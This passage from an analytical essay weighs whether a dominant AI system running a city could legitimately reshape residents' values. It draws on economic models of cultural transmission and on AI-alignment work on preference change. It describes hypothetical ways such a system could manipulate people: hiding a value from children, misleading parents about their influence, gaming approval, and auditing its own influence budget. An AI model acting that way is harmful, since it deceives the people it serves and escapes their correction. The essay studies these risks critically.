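A reader replied that parents change their children much less than they hope to. For example, adults between 35 and 44 see the same films as children because the children choose. Children want what their friends have and what they see in advertisements, and many traits are heritable, so parents have little control over how a child turns out. The reader also thinks that laws against trying to change a child's sexual orientation exist because the attempts harm children, not because they succeed. The reader does accept that sufficiently advanced technology could persuade people of anything, but doubts that this will matter in the period when AI is most dangerous.

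The reply is right that influence takes more than superior knowledge, but parents may matter more than it implies. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* cites research on three generations of families in which parents strongly and directly influenced their children's political learning, probably through both upbringing and genes. And if friends and advertisements outweigh parents' influence, the example gives little reassurance about the city, where the system would choose the advertisements and could influence the friends.

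Kulveit's comparison has a different weakness. A five-year-old knows less than her parents and also has few settled values. An adult would know less than a very capable AI but would already have settled values. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what the system could make adults believe than to what it could make them care about. It fits the girl who starts school in the city much better than it fits the man of fifty.

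### Values in unfamiliar conditions

A system might also unsettle people's values without trying to. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, sees no reason to think that human values are more robust than an image classifier, which can be reliable on ordinary photographs but fail on unusual ones or on ones altered slightly to fool it. People's judgments about what matters may be sensible only in conditions like those in which their values developed, and almost random elsewhere.

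On this argument, even an AI that sincerely tries to help could corrupt the values of the people it serves:

- It could give them so much power, or such strange new situations, that their moral development can't keep up.
- It could invent pleasures that some part of them can't resist, like far stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media.
- While searching for what they most want, it could come across the inputs on which their judgment fails, much as someone searches for a picture that fools a classifier.
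- It could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because they asked for its honest opinion.

None of these needs to overpower people's settled values. A settled concern for living forests doesn't help a resident decide whether a perfect simulation of a forest would do just as well, because nothing in her life has fixed her answer to that question. Her answer may then influence how she feels about real forests. The survey panels couldn't have detected this weakness, since they ask people the same familiar questions each time.

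One objection is that people's values can't be mistaken the way a classifier can, because there is no correct label to compare them with. Wei Dai answers that if someone's judgments become close to random in unfamiliar situations, it seems wrong to treat those judgments as what the person really values.

Another AI safety researcher replied that people, unlike classifiers, can reason explicitly and know roughly what they know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is too strange for their quick reactions. Explicit reasoning has also coped well with a world very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Wei Dai grants that reasoning and intuition can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. This may be enough to stop most attempts by other people to exploit them. But both can err in the same direction, as when people want something to be true, or one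 can be so confident that it overrides the other. Wei Dai cites Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders overcame both, and expects the check to fail more often against a stronger optimiser.

Another commenter trusts instinct more than reasoning. A grand theory may convince someone that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may be all that stops them. If that is right, the stubbornness found in the surveys is useful because it keeps people from following a clever argument to a terrible conclusion. It would help less against the new pleasures on Wei Dai's list, which appeal directly to instinct. A resident who notices a conflict between her reasoning and her instincts still has to decide which to follow, and Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows what the safe choice would be.

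## The argument that preferences are always made by society

One reply to the worry about a dominant AI system is that society has always shaped what people want, and the system would only take over that role. If no AI system had taken over the city, the girl who started school that year would still have got most of her values from other people. Her parents would have taught her some, and teachers, employers, advertisers and perhaps a church would have supplied others, mostly without asking her. The reply assumes that institutions form what people want, which some economists deny.

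### What people learn from their work and their neighbours

Some of the best evidence concerns jobs. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and several colleagues surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who made their own decisions at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up their children. When Kohn's team followed the same people over time, they found that jobs changed people, and also that more independent people tended to end up in more independent jobs. Bowles, who reviews this research, also describes a Swedish study from a period when employers were redesigning many jobs. Between 1968 and 1974, workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both.

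People also absorb values from those who live around them. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton compared herders with farmers and found that herders valued independence more. But farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. A community's usual way of life therefore seems to influence even the people who live differently. The linguist William Labov, who studied how accents change in Philadelphia, concluded that people learn to speak from friends and rivals, not from teachers or radio announcers. If preferences spread like accents, as Bowles thinks, mass media may matter less than the people around us.

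Rewards and punishments can have side effects on people's motives. In one experiment, groups of five played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Some groups first played a version in which contributing the maximum was best for each player as well as for the group. Then everyone played the ordinary version, where a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. Among the groups that could talk before each round, those that had started with the first version contributed less than those that had only played the ordinary one. The experimenters attributed this to players getting no practice in the first version at putting fairness ahead of self-interest.

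*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weaken people's concern for others, but sometimes strengthen it. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) reported an experiment in which people cared less about others in more anonymous settings, and market competition also reduced their concern.

Bowles admits that little of the evidence he reviewed would convince a determined sceptic, and that nobody knows how long traits formed in one setting last after people leave it. But if the findings hold, the city's system could make residents less independent without propaganda, just by having their assistants tell them what to do next at work.

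### The case for fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everybody, like the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they look for the cause in prices, incomes, knowledge or skills.

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine goods with time and skill to produce what they actually want, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more enjoyment from each hour of it, so she may listen more than she used to, although her taste for enjoyment is the same. Stigler and Becker call the skill she has built up consumption capital.

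They explain advertising in a similar way. If a product costs *p* and a buyer believes that each unit gives her an amount *g* of what she really wants, then the price she faces for what she wants is

$$\pi = \frac{p}{g}$$

Suppose a tram ticket costs 2 and a resident expects one unit of comfort from the ride. If a campaign convinces her that she will get two units, the price of each unit of comfort falls from 2 to 1, and she takes the tram more often. The campaign has changed her knowledge, which Stigler and Becker say can be "real or fancied", but not her taste for comfort.

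A system could still greatly affect people whose tastes were fixed. Suppose the man who was fifty when the system took over and the girl who started school that year have exactly the same taste for nature. He grew up near the forest and knows its birds, so he gets five times as much from an hour there as she does. If they would spend the same amount of time there, he might put its loss at 20 points and she might put it at 4. As before, clearing the land brings a benefit of 5. Even when both know that the forest is alive, he opposes clearing it (5 − 20 = −15) and she supports it (5 − 4 = +1). These match the results for the misinformed resident and the resident whose values had changed. Stigler and Becker would say that the girl has the same values as the man and only lacks practice.

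The system could make sure she never gets any. Stigler and Becker give a reason why it would succeed more with her than with him. Older people have already invested in skills that suit the old way of life, and they have few years left to benefit from new ones, so a lasting change in their surroundings affects them less.

Stigler and Becker disagree with Bowles mainly about what happens if somebody later takes the girl for walks in the forest. They would say she is gaining the skill to satisfy a taste she always had, while Bowles would say she might be acquiring a new one. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle this, because any change in tastes can be redescribed as a change in some hidden skill. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The thesis seems least useful for explaining core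 values. A woman who wants a forest to survive although she will never visit it isn't obviously producing any enjoyment that practice could make easier to produce.

Their theory does imply one limit on a dominant system's incentive to change what people want. Advertising is most profitable when customers have close substitutes for what they really want, because a small advantage then wins a lot of business. The only transport system in a city would therefore gain less from persuading passengers. But this assumes that the advertiser wants income, and a system that sought approval could still gain from making people like its trams.

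### Why "nothing new" is only half an answer

Someone who accepts that institutions form preferences can still be unconcerned by the city's system, because governments took over much of children's upbringing long ago. The philosopher Ernest Gellner argued that industrial economies needed people who could deal with strangers, so families and villages handed their children over to specialists who taught a standard curriculum. Bowles thinks this made people's values more uniform.

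Schools may also prepare children for the institutions that will later judge them. In two American studies from the early 1970s, supervisors rated employees highly if colleagues called them dependable and punctual, and poorly if colleagues called them creative or independent. Teachers' grades followed almost the same pattern, after allowing for test scores. Bowles warns against generalising from this, but if the pattern is typical, an AI system that raised children to suit itself would be continuing an old practice.

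The argument is right that nobody can object to the system merely because it forms values, since every child grows up with values that someone influenced. But the argument also comes close to implying that a dominant AI system would change what people want. If whoever runs the schools and workplaces forms people's values, then a system that runs all of them will form most people's values. People would have the same values as they would have had without the system only if it ran these institutions as people would have, and kept changing them as people would have.

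The second condition is harder to meet. The psychoanalysts Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby studied a Mexican village and concluded that every society has misfits whose character doesn't suit its way of life. When the economy changes, some of these misfits prosper and go on to influence the laws and schools that form the next generation. Societies have been able to change partly because they never made everyone alike. A girl whose church contradicts her school has to work out which to believe, but she wouldn't have to if every institution told her the same thing. People who claim that an AI would do nothing new overlook this difference.

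### A ruler that forms its own judges

Other people draw a darker conclusion from the same evidence. If a ruler's institutions form people's values, people judge the ruler by standards it gave them.

Kohn's findings suggest how this could happen in the city. If the system organised work so that residents seldom decided anything for themselves, they would come to care less about self-direction, raise their children to care less about it too, and mind less that a machine governs them. The system's approval rating would rise, although it governed no better than before.

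Punishment could have a similar effect. Bowles cites the political theorist Michael Taylor, who suggested that a strong state may produce the selfishness it claims to restrain. In a laboratory experiment, workers put in less effort when employers could monitor them and fine them for shirking, perhaps because the fines destroyed their goodwill. A system that fined every small offence might therefore lead residents to behave well only when they expect a fine, and seeing each other behave this way would convince them that the fines were necessary.

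*A model of cultural transmission, voting and political ideology* (Bisin and Verdier, 2000) uses a formal model to show that how parents bring up their children and what majorities vote for can each affect the other. The same society can then follow any of several paths, depending on which one people expect. If so, a system that controlled what residents expected might be able to choose the path while leaving their votes free.

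People's approval of a ruler that educated them is weaker evidence that it governs well, but it is still evidence. Most East Germans voted against a party that had run their schools for forty years. Some standards, such as a dislike of hunger, also need little teaching. Voters in democracies often went to state schools too, so their approval has a milder version of the same problem.

A better test is whether anyone is left whose standards came from somewhere else. The city has neighbours and, for a few decades, the man of fifty and others his age. A singleton would have no neighbours, and after his generation died, only the standards they had passed on to their children would be left. So the argument gets stronger over time and as the system's territory grows. How quickly this happens depends on how well parents can hand down a value that the rest of society doesn't support.

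### How a value passes from parents to children

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a model of this process. In Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, each parent has one child and one of two traits. Call the traits *a*, caring about forests for their own sake, and *b*, not caring about them. A parent with trait *a* passes it on directly with probability *τ* (tau). If that fails, the child copies an adult chosen at random from the whole society. With *q* as the share of adults who care about forests, the probability that a child ends up caring is

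$$P_{aa} = \tau_a + (1-\tau_a)\,q \qquad \text{if the parent cares}$$

$$P_{ba} = (1-\tau_b)\,q \qquad \text{if the parent doesn't}$$

Over one generation, the share then changes to

$$q' = q + q(1-q)(\tau_a - \tau_b)$$

If the two probabilities are fixed, the trait whose parents succeed more often eventually takes over completely. That would make minority values very fragile, yet many ethnic and religious minorities have lasted for centuries. Bisin and Verdier explain this by letting parents choose how hard to try. Trying is costly, and parents want their children to share their own values. With a simple cost function, their best choices are

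$$\tau_a = (1-q)\,\Delta V_a, \qquad \tau_b = q\,\Delta V_b$$

Here Δ*V* measures how much a parent minds having a child with the other trait. Parents in a small minority try harder to pass on their trait than parents in the majority, whose children will probably pick it up outside the family even if they ignore their parents.

This effect can be strong. In an illustrative population of 500 families, 100 care about forests, and Δ*V* is 0.75 for everyone. Parents who care succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 15%.

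- Of the 100 children whose parents care, 60 learn it at home. The other 40 copy someone at random, and 8 of them happen to copy an adult who cares. That makes 68.
- Of the 400 children whose parents don't care, 60 learn that at home and 340 copy someone at random. A fifth of those, another 68, come to care about forests.

The share has risen from 20% to 27%, and half of the children who care come from families that don't. Over many generations, the share would settle at 50%. If forest lovers minded less than other parents, with Δ*V* at 0.2 against 0.8, it would settle at 20%, so both values survive in either case.

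The result depends on parents being able to pass on a trait by themselves. In another version, which Bisin and Verdier name after the saying that it takes a village to raise a child, parents can pass on a trait directly only if the child also meets someone outside the home who has it. Parents in a small minority then have little reason to try, and their trait dies out even though nobody is suppressing it.

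### When society never shows the trait

Now suppose the city's system controls the social source. Teachers, stories and assistants never present anyone who cares about forests for their own sake, and children don't learn it from other adults. In Bisin and Verdier's equations, children can then get the trait only from their parents:

$$q' = \tau_a\, q$$

If parents succeed 60% of the time, 60% of the starting share is left after one generation, 36% after two and

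$$0.6^5 \approx 8\%$$

after five. A trait that began with a fifth of the city would be down to about one resident in 64. All the numbers here are illustrative, and the number of years matters as much as the percentages. Five generations take well over a century. By the time the girl is an adult, more than half of the original share would remain.

Parents who notice what is happening will try harder, because they can no longer hope that society will help. With Δ*V* still at 0.75, their success rate rises from 60% to 75%. That slows the decline, but the share still falls in every generation. Even in an open society, minority parents sometimes fail to pass on their values. The values survive there because some children from other families adopt them, and the system has stopped that from happening.

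The system could also weaken parents' influence at home. A child whose mother tells her that forests matter might ask her AI assistant about it and hear a friendly counterargument. Suppose this halves the effect of parents' efforts. Parents then try only half as hard, because trying is less worthwhile, and their success rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

It might be enough to mislead the parents. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) describes a model in which parents misjudge how effective they are or how common their trait is. If the system convinced parents that they had half as much influence as they really have, they would try half as hard. It could reduce their effort even further by convincing them that 80% of the city shared their love of forests. They would then leave most of the teaching to society, which in fact would do none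 of it.

| What happens | Parents' success rate | Left after one generation | Left after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents don't respond | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Parents try harder | 75% | 75% | 24% |
| They believe they have half their real influence | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.7% |
| The system halves the effect of their effort | 19% | 19% | 0.02% |
| They believe 80% of the city agrees with them | 15% | 15% | 0.008% |

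Several things could save the trait, including imperfect control. Suppose parents who love forests try harder to pass the trait on, while other families hardly bother to teach indifference because they count on society's support. The trait can then recover once children have about a quarter of the contact with forest lovers that they would have had without the system. In this model, censorship would therefore fail if it hid half of these people from children, but would work if it hid nearly all of them.

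A few people might also come to care about forests on their own. If parents who hold this value pass it on 60% of the time, and 1% of other families' children discover it for themselves, the share of people who hold it settles at about 2.4% instead of falling to zero. Values that come easily to human beings would settle at a higher share.

Strong commitment helps too. With Δ*V* at 0.95, parents who try harder would preserve 77% of their starting share after five generations. Bisin and Verdier's review describes work by the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho in which schools or mainstream media always transmit one official trait, and people who reject it form organisations that demand participation from their members. The groups most opposed to the mainstream hold together best. So the values of strict religious communities might well survive in the city, while a mild fondness for beetles and old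 trees disappears.

But the parents in this model are probably too stubborn. They judge a child's life by their own values, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. In another paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) consider parents with perfect empathy, who care only about how well the child's life goes by the child's own standards. In that case, preferences become uniform even without a dominant system. Real parents are likely to be somewhere in between. If the city gave its best jobs to people who never made a fuss about forests, a loving mother might decide not to raise the subject with her daughter.

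The model also leaves out adults who change their minds and children who rebel. Its most useful lesson is that a minority value gets its strength mostly from contact with the rest of society, and less from the family than parents might think.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Schools, churches and national governments have all shaped values on a large scale, but they were made up of people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this has protected humanity more than anyone noticed. They accept that culture forms much of what people want, but say it has stayed roughly favourable to people because it needed people to produce it and pass it on.

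In this argument, ideas and customs compete for followers. Useful ones, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that had them did well. Harmful ones spread too, but the communities they ruined tended to lose out to others, and the ideas disappeared with them. Even the most murderous ideology needed enough living followers to survive.

AI could remove that limit. AI systems can already write songs and stories, keep people company and discuss ideas with them, and increasingly they can do these things with one another. An idea might then spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, fairly harmless example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, and their posts became training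 data for later models. A few lines of instructions could later make another company's model behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster, which would give people less time to learn which new ideas are dangerous.

A world with dozens of competing AI systems, none of them dominant or seeking power, could also end up with values that its people would not otherwise have adopted. People might turn to AI companions because they are endlessly patient, and publishers might use AI writers because they are cheap. Anyone who refused to use AI would lose readers or money.

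The historical part of the argument is open to challenge. Long before the paper appeared, Bowles wrote that the long survival of harmful norms was "hardly open to question", and gave blood feuds as an example. He saw no general reason why the way people acquire values should lead them to the ones that are best for them. Kulveit and colleagues call the old protection imperfect and claim only that it ruled out the very worst. This claim is more modest, but it is hard to test.

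Another objection is that people would still be the audience. If their AI systems served them faithfully, people could ask for stories and companions that were good for them, and for a warning when an idea was bad for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each system faithful would be enough, because competition would still reward whatever spreads best. They are forecasting a situation that has never existed, and Sydney is weak evidence for their forecast.

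Even so, the "nothing new" reply does not address one part of the argument. Teachers and priests who spread a ruinous idea usually had to live, along with their children, among the people who believed it, whereas an AI system might not be harmed at all by what it teaches.

A single AI system in charge would have no rivals, so it wouldn't face the competition that drives the drift described in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It could reserve teaching and storytelling for human beings, and nobody could undercut them with a cheaper substitute. But if it ruled everywhere, it would also end the competition between communities that used to limit the damage from bad ideas.

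## Which changes of preference are legitimate

The girl who started school in the year the system took over is now thirty-six. She rates the loss of a living forest at 4 points, while her grandmother rated it at 20. She likes the city and is glad the system brought her up. She still sincerely approves after an interviewer explains how it chose her lessons and news. The man who was fifty at the takeover thinks the system took something from her, but she thinks he is sentimental about trees.

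Her approval would be better evidence if she could easily have disapproved. Suppose the system is so effective at winning people round that 95% of residents approve of what it made of them, whether or not the change was good. Then her approval gives the interviewer no evidence either way. If only 40% of the people changed for the worse approved, while 95% of those changed for the better still did, her approval could take an interviewer from even odds to 70% confidence that the change was good. So the value of her approval depends on how much power the system has over approval, which is part of what she and the old man disagree about.

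Asking people beforehand doesn't settle the matter either. An American who supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972 might have been appalled to learn that he would one day dance at his granddaughter's mixed wedding, but few people would now call his change of heart illegitimate. Education fails the same test, since a six-year-old who wants to play would refuse most of the lessons that turn her into a reader. A rule requiring prior consent would leave everyone with the values they had when it took effect.

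### Choosing for someone who will change

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem in personal decisions, such as whether to have children. Carroll and colleagues review this work. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted in 2006 that anyone could make such decisions rationally, because they change the standards by which the person judges them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgment. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might manipulate her into that judgment, and suggested that she should approve of it both before and after. This is a better safeguard, but the man at the wedding does not meet it, and the girl could not have approved beforehand because she had no view about forests at six.

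Pettigrew has also proposed that people who expect to change should weigh up the preferences of their different selves:

$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here *u* is a self's rating of the choice and *w* is the weight given to that rating. Say a resident's present self rates a change in her values at −10 and her future self would rate it at +6. She should refuse the change if both selves get a weight of 0.5, since the total is −2, but accept it if her present self gets 0.3 and her future self 0.7, which brings the total to +1.2.

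Pettigrew wrote about people choosing for themselves, who can decide how much weight to give their earlier and later selves. A system that chose for them would also set those weights, and weights that look fair can decide the outcome in its favour. Suppose a woman's original self scores a change in her preferences at −10, her later self scores it at +6, and each self's score is weighted by the number of years she has it. If the system changes her after five years out of thirty-five, her original self contributes 5 × −10 = −50 and her later self contributes 30 × 6 = +180. The total is +130, and it would be higher if the system changed her earlier.

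### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983), his book on adaptive preferences, after the fable. People form these preferences without meaning to, in response to what they can get. A resident who grew fond of trams because she never had anything else may be like the fox. If so, a survey of satisfied passengers overstates how well the city serves them, because losing the night buses also made them stop wanting night buses.

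Adapting preferences to circumstances is often sensible. If a runner loses a leg and comes to love chess, it would be cruel to tell her that the love isn't really hers. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, particularly if the person endorses them on reflection.

The harder case is a woman who never expected schooling or paid work and asks for neither. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care and obedience at face value when they formed under inequality. Reflection may not distinguish her case from the runner's, because both people could sincerely endorse what they now want. Her case differs because other people closed off her options, could reopen them, and may benefit from her not asking.

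The residents' position is closer to hers. A system that aims for satisfied residents gains every time one of them stops wanting something it doesn't provide. The natural check is to run night buses for a few years and see whether people still prefer trams. But the system would have to pay for an experiment that could only create demands. Some people would also be too old or too settled to switch, even if their preference had formed unfairly.

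### Judging the process

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that AI systems must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, and someone can judge that without deciding whether the new values are good. The essays in Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* illustrate this with three people who come to love jazz:

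- Daniel suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks, and could stop whenever he liked.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members.
- Finley watches what a recommender system serves up and becomes obsessed.

Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann looks at how much the person directs the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change passes, Elsa's fails and Finley's is somewhere in between. By this standard the girl's upbringing looks bad, since she could hardly redirect a process that included every school and every news source. But no child directs much of her own education, and Ammann offers the standard as a starting point that still has to account for parenting and schools. The standard would also rule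 out pressing a button that made everybody on Earth peaceful, unless people could back out.

Other criteria run into trouble too. The most obvious is informed endorsement, under which a change is legitimate if the person knows the relevant facts and agrees. In a well-known thought experiment, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. If he accepts, he is slightly more likely to accept the next one. The city's system could do the same to a resident by offering her a tax rebate every January for taking a course that honestly promises to reduce her concern for forests by 5%. If she accepts every year for thirty years, her weight for the forest falls from 20 to

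$$20 \times 0.95^{30} \approx 4.3$$

She knew all the facts and agreed to every step, yet she might have refused the whole package at the start.

Another possible test is whether the change came about without manipulation. If manipulation means deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, a system could remake a society without manipulating anyone. It could route footpaths away from the forest, give people jobs with few decisions to make, and answer every question truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also influenced the judge while reporting every result honestly. If manipulation instead means any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, the test is too strict. It would rule out antidepressants, which bypass reasoning, even though someone who wants to live again after taking them has no complaint.

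A third proposal would allow any process that the person would accept if she understood it. This is a good test for secret methods, since few people would have joined Elsa's cult after reading an honest description of it. But she would judge the process by her own standards, which the system may also have supplied. Someone who grew up believing that good governments shape their citizens might accept almost anything. The test can also block good changes. A segregationist who understood that working beside Black colleagues would wear down his prejudice might have turned down the job.

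Finally, one could measure how far people's preferences have moved from the baseline. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but the baseline may itself be bad. If residents were already becoming addicted to gambling before the takeover, a system that helped them quit would count as a larger influence than one that let the addiction develop.

### The criteria as objectives

Carroll and colleagues show what happens when a system treats criteria like these as objectives to maximise. In their Dynamic Reward model, judging outcomes by a person's preferences before, during or after the change could each cause harm. They also examine five other objectives. The table shows what a system pursuing each one would do with Bob, whom it can turn into a conspiracy theorist; Diana, whom it can nudge to exercise when she is tired; and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life.

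| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged (original self) | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged (changed self) | Converts him | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
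| Unambiguously desirable | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |

Bob and Diana get the same treatment in every row because the numbers in their examples are identical. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to get Diana off the sofa. No objective that uses only the ratings can do both, because the ratings don't include whatever makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. This supports Ammann's view that one has to look at the process, but somebody would also have to describe that process to the system in a form it could use.

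**Natural shifts.** The system judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if it had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The standard for the girl would be what she would have grown up to want without the system, not what she wanted at six. The system could still change her, as Derek's case shows. Left alone, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so by that standard the system should make him one. The objective also gives the system no reason to improve people. If the girl would have grown up prejudiced, the standard would be what that prejudiced woman wanted.

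Under **constrained real-time reward**, the system serves people's current preferences at each moment, but only in ways that don't change how those preferences would otherwise develop. This rules out influence by definition. It also rules out most of what a government does, because better schools and shorter journeys change what people want too. In most of the paper's examples, the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

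A system with a myopic reward optimizes only for the next step, but it can still influence people quickly, for example through clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really myopic. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked each video by how long the user was predicted to keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a system always picks the item with the best prediction and retrains on the results, it will end up behaving like a long-term planner, provided its predictions are accurate enough. A city system that chose each day's announcement by predicted approval a year later would be myopic in form but would still optimize for a long-term result.

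Under **privileged reward**, one chosen version of the person judges everything. That version might be an ideal one, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should follow what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can interview the ideal version of a resident, so the city's system would rely on its own estimate of her. A resident who disagreed with the estimate would have no way to correct it, because the system could attribute her objection to her less than ideal self. Another weakness, as Derek's case shows, is that serving one version of a person can mean turning him into a different one.

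### Giving every possible self a veto

The remaining objective responds to a fault in real-time reward. In one of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates both 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone gives a total reward of 50, while influencing her at every step but the last gives 185. Maximizing real-time reward therefore means influencing her, even though she would rather be left alone both before and after the influence.

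To prevent this, Carroll and colleagues call a policy *π* unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about expects at least as much from it as from doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version of a person without making it worse for another. This still allows some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

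Bob's case goes differently. If the system shows him conspiracy theories on *k* steps out of *H*, his original self scores the result at

$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

He would have scored 10*H* if left alone, so he vetoes any policy with even one such step. Diana's tired self vetoes the nudges for the same reason. Doing nothing is the only policy that all their possible selves accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

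A very persuasive system would have even less room to act, because the rule takes into account every version of a person that the system could create. If the system could turn a resident into someone who hates hospitals, that possible version of the resident would have a veto over hospitals. A workable rule would have to exclude some possible versions, and someone would have to decide which ones.

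### What "doing nothing" means for a government

The natural-shifts, constrained and unambiguously desirable objectives all depend on comparing the system's policy with doing nothing. Even for social media, researchers disagree about what counts as doing nothing. They have compared recommender systems with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random posts, with other recommenders and with no platform.

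Changes of preference are harder to judge across a whole city. Suppose the system has run a city's schools for thirty years, and the city's eighteen-year-olds rate the loss of a living forest at 12 points on average. They might have rated it at 20 if the previous government's schools had continued, at 9 in schools like the neighbouring city's, and at 6 if the system had closed the schools and left children to their families. With these invented numbers, the same lessons could count as lowering the value students place on the forest by 8 points or raising it by 3 or 6, depending on the comparison. Nobody would know what the old schools would have taught by now, and the system would be making the estimate.

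The choice of what counts as doing nothing can also turn the strictest objective into one of the loosest, so that the rule that forbade an app to nudge Diana would let a government convert Bob to conspiracy theories. If doing nothing means that the system actually stops, hospitals close and the taps run dry. Suppose every version of Bob rates that collapse at −1,000. His original self rates running water plus conspiracy theories at −100, and his converted self rates the same package at +100. Both prefer the package to collapse, so neither can veto it. It also passes the final comparison, because the converted Bob prefers it to running water alone.

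### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from the premise that AI systems will influence what people want, and tries to set limits. In its framework, a system aims for its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. The one called bounded influence compares her expected preferences at each time under the system's policy *π* with those under a baseline policy:

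$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The gap may never exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a budget *B*. These limits work well against the yearly tax rebates that defeated informed endorsement. If the baseline stays at 20 and the maximum gap is 5 points, the system has to stop after the fifth course, when the resident's weight for the forest is about 15.5.

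The formula has a loophole, though, because it compares averages. A system could toss a coin to decide whether to make her a zealot, 8 points above the baseline, or a cynic, 8 points below it. Her expected weight would stay at 20, so the system would use none of its budget. The constraint also needs a baseline, and the paper allows different ones for different settings, such as a human tutor for education. It concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

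The other four constraints would restrain the city's system in some ways:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values. It would count against an addictive video feed, but not against making someone a perfectly consistent fanatic. It would also treat the doubts of a girl whose church contradicts her school as a cost.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much she regrets when she looks back at the end. The thirty-six-year-old regrets nothing, so her upbringing passes.
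- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to worsen factual errors that shape preferences. It couldn't tell her that a living forest was scrub. It could still wear down how much she cares, because the constraint excludes moral disagreement.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The more certain it is, the less this restrains it.

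The paper leaves others to choose the baseline, the budget and how to measure compliance. It also separates an AI's actions from how the AI presents information and options. Designers and institutions are supposed to control the presentation, but in the city the system would control it, set its own budget and check its own compliance.

### Laws and developers' rules

As one remedy, Jan Kulveit suggests in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that the law could protect adults' minds as it now protects children's. Kulveit says that this may not work, and that economists could then no longer start from classical liberal assumptions about adults.

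One reader of the essay pointed out that the law has no good way to track changes in a child's preferences, so it instead bans sexual relationships between adults and minors, whatever the minors have come to want. Lawmakers could treat AI similarly, for instance by forbidding one system to run both the schools and the news. An inspector could enforce that rule without measuring anybody's values, which would avoid most of the problems with baselines and approval. Lawmakers would have to act before a system became dominant.

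Existing law gives little guidance on which changes of preference are legitimate. Human rights law protects freedom of thought, but Chatham House's *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) found few court decisions on it outside religion and conscience, and called for work on how to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

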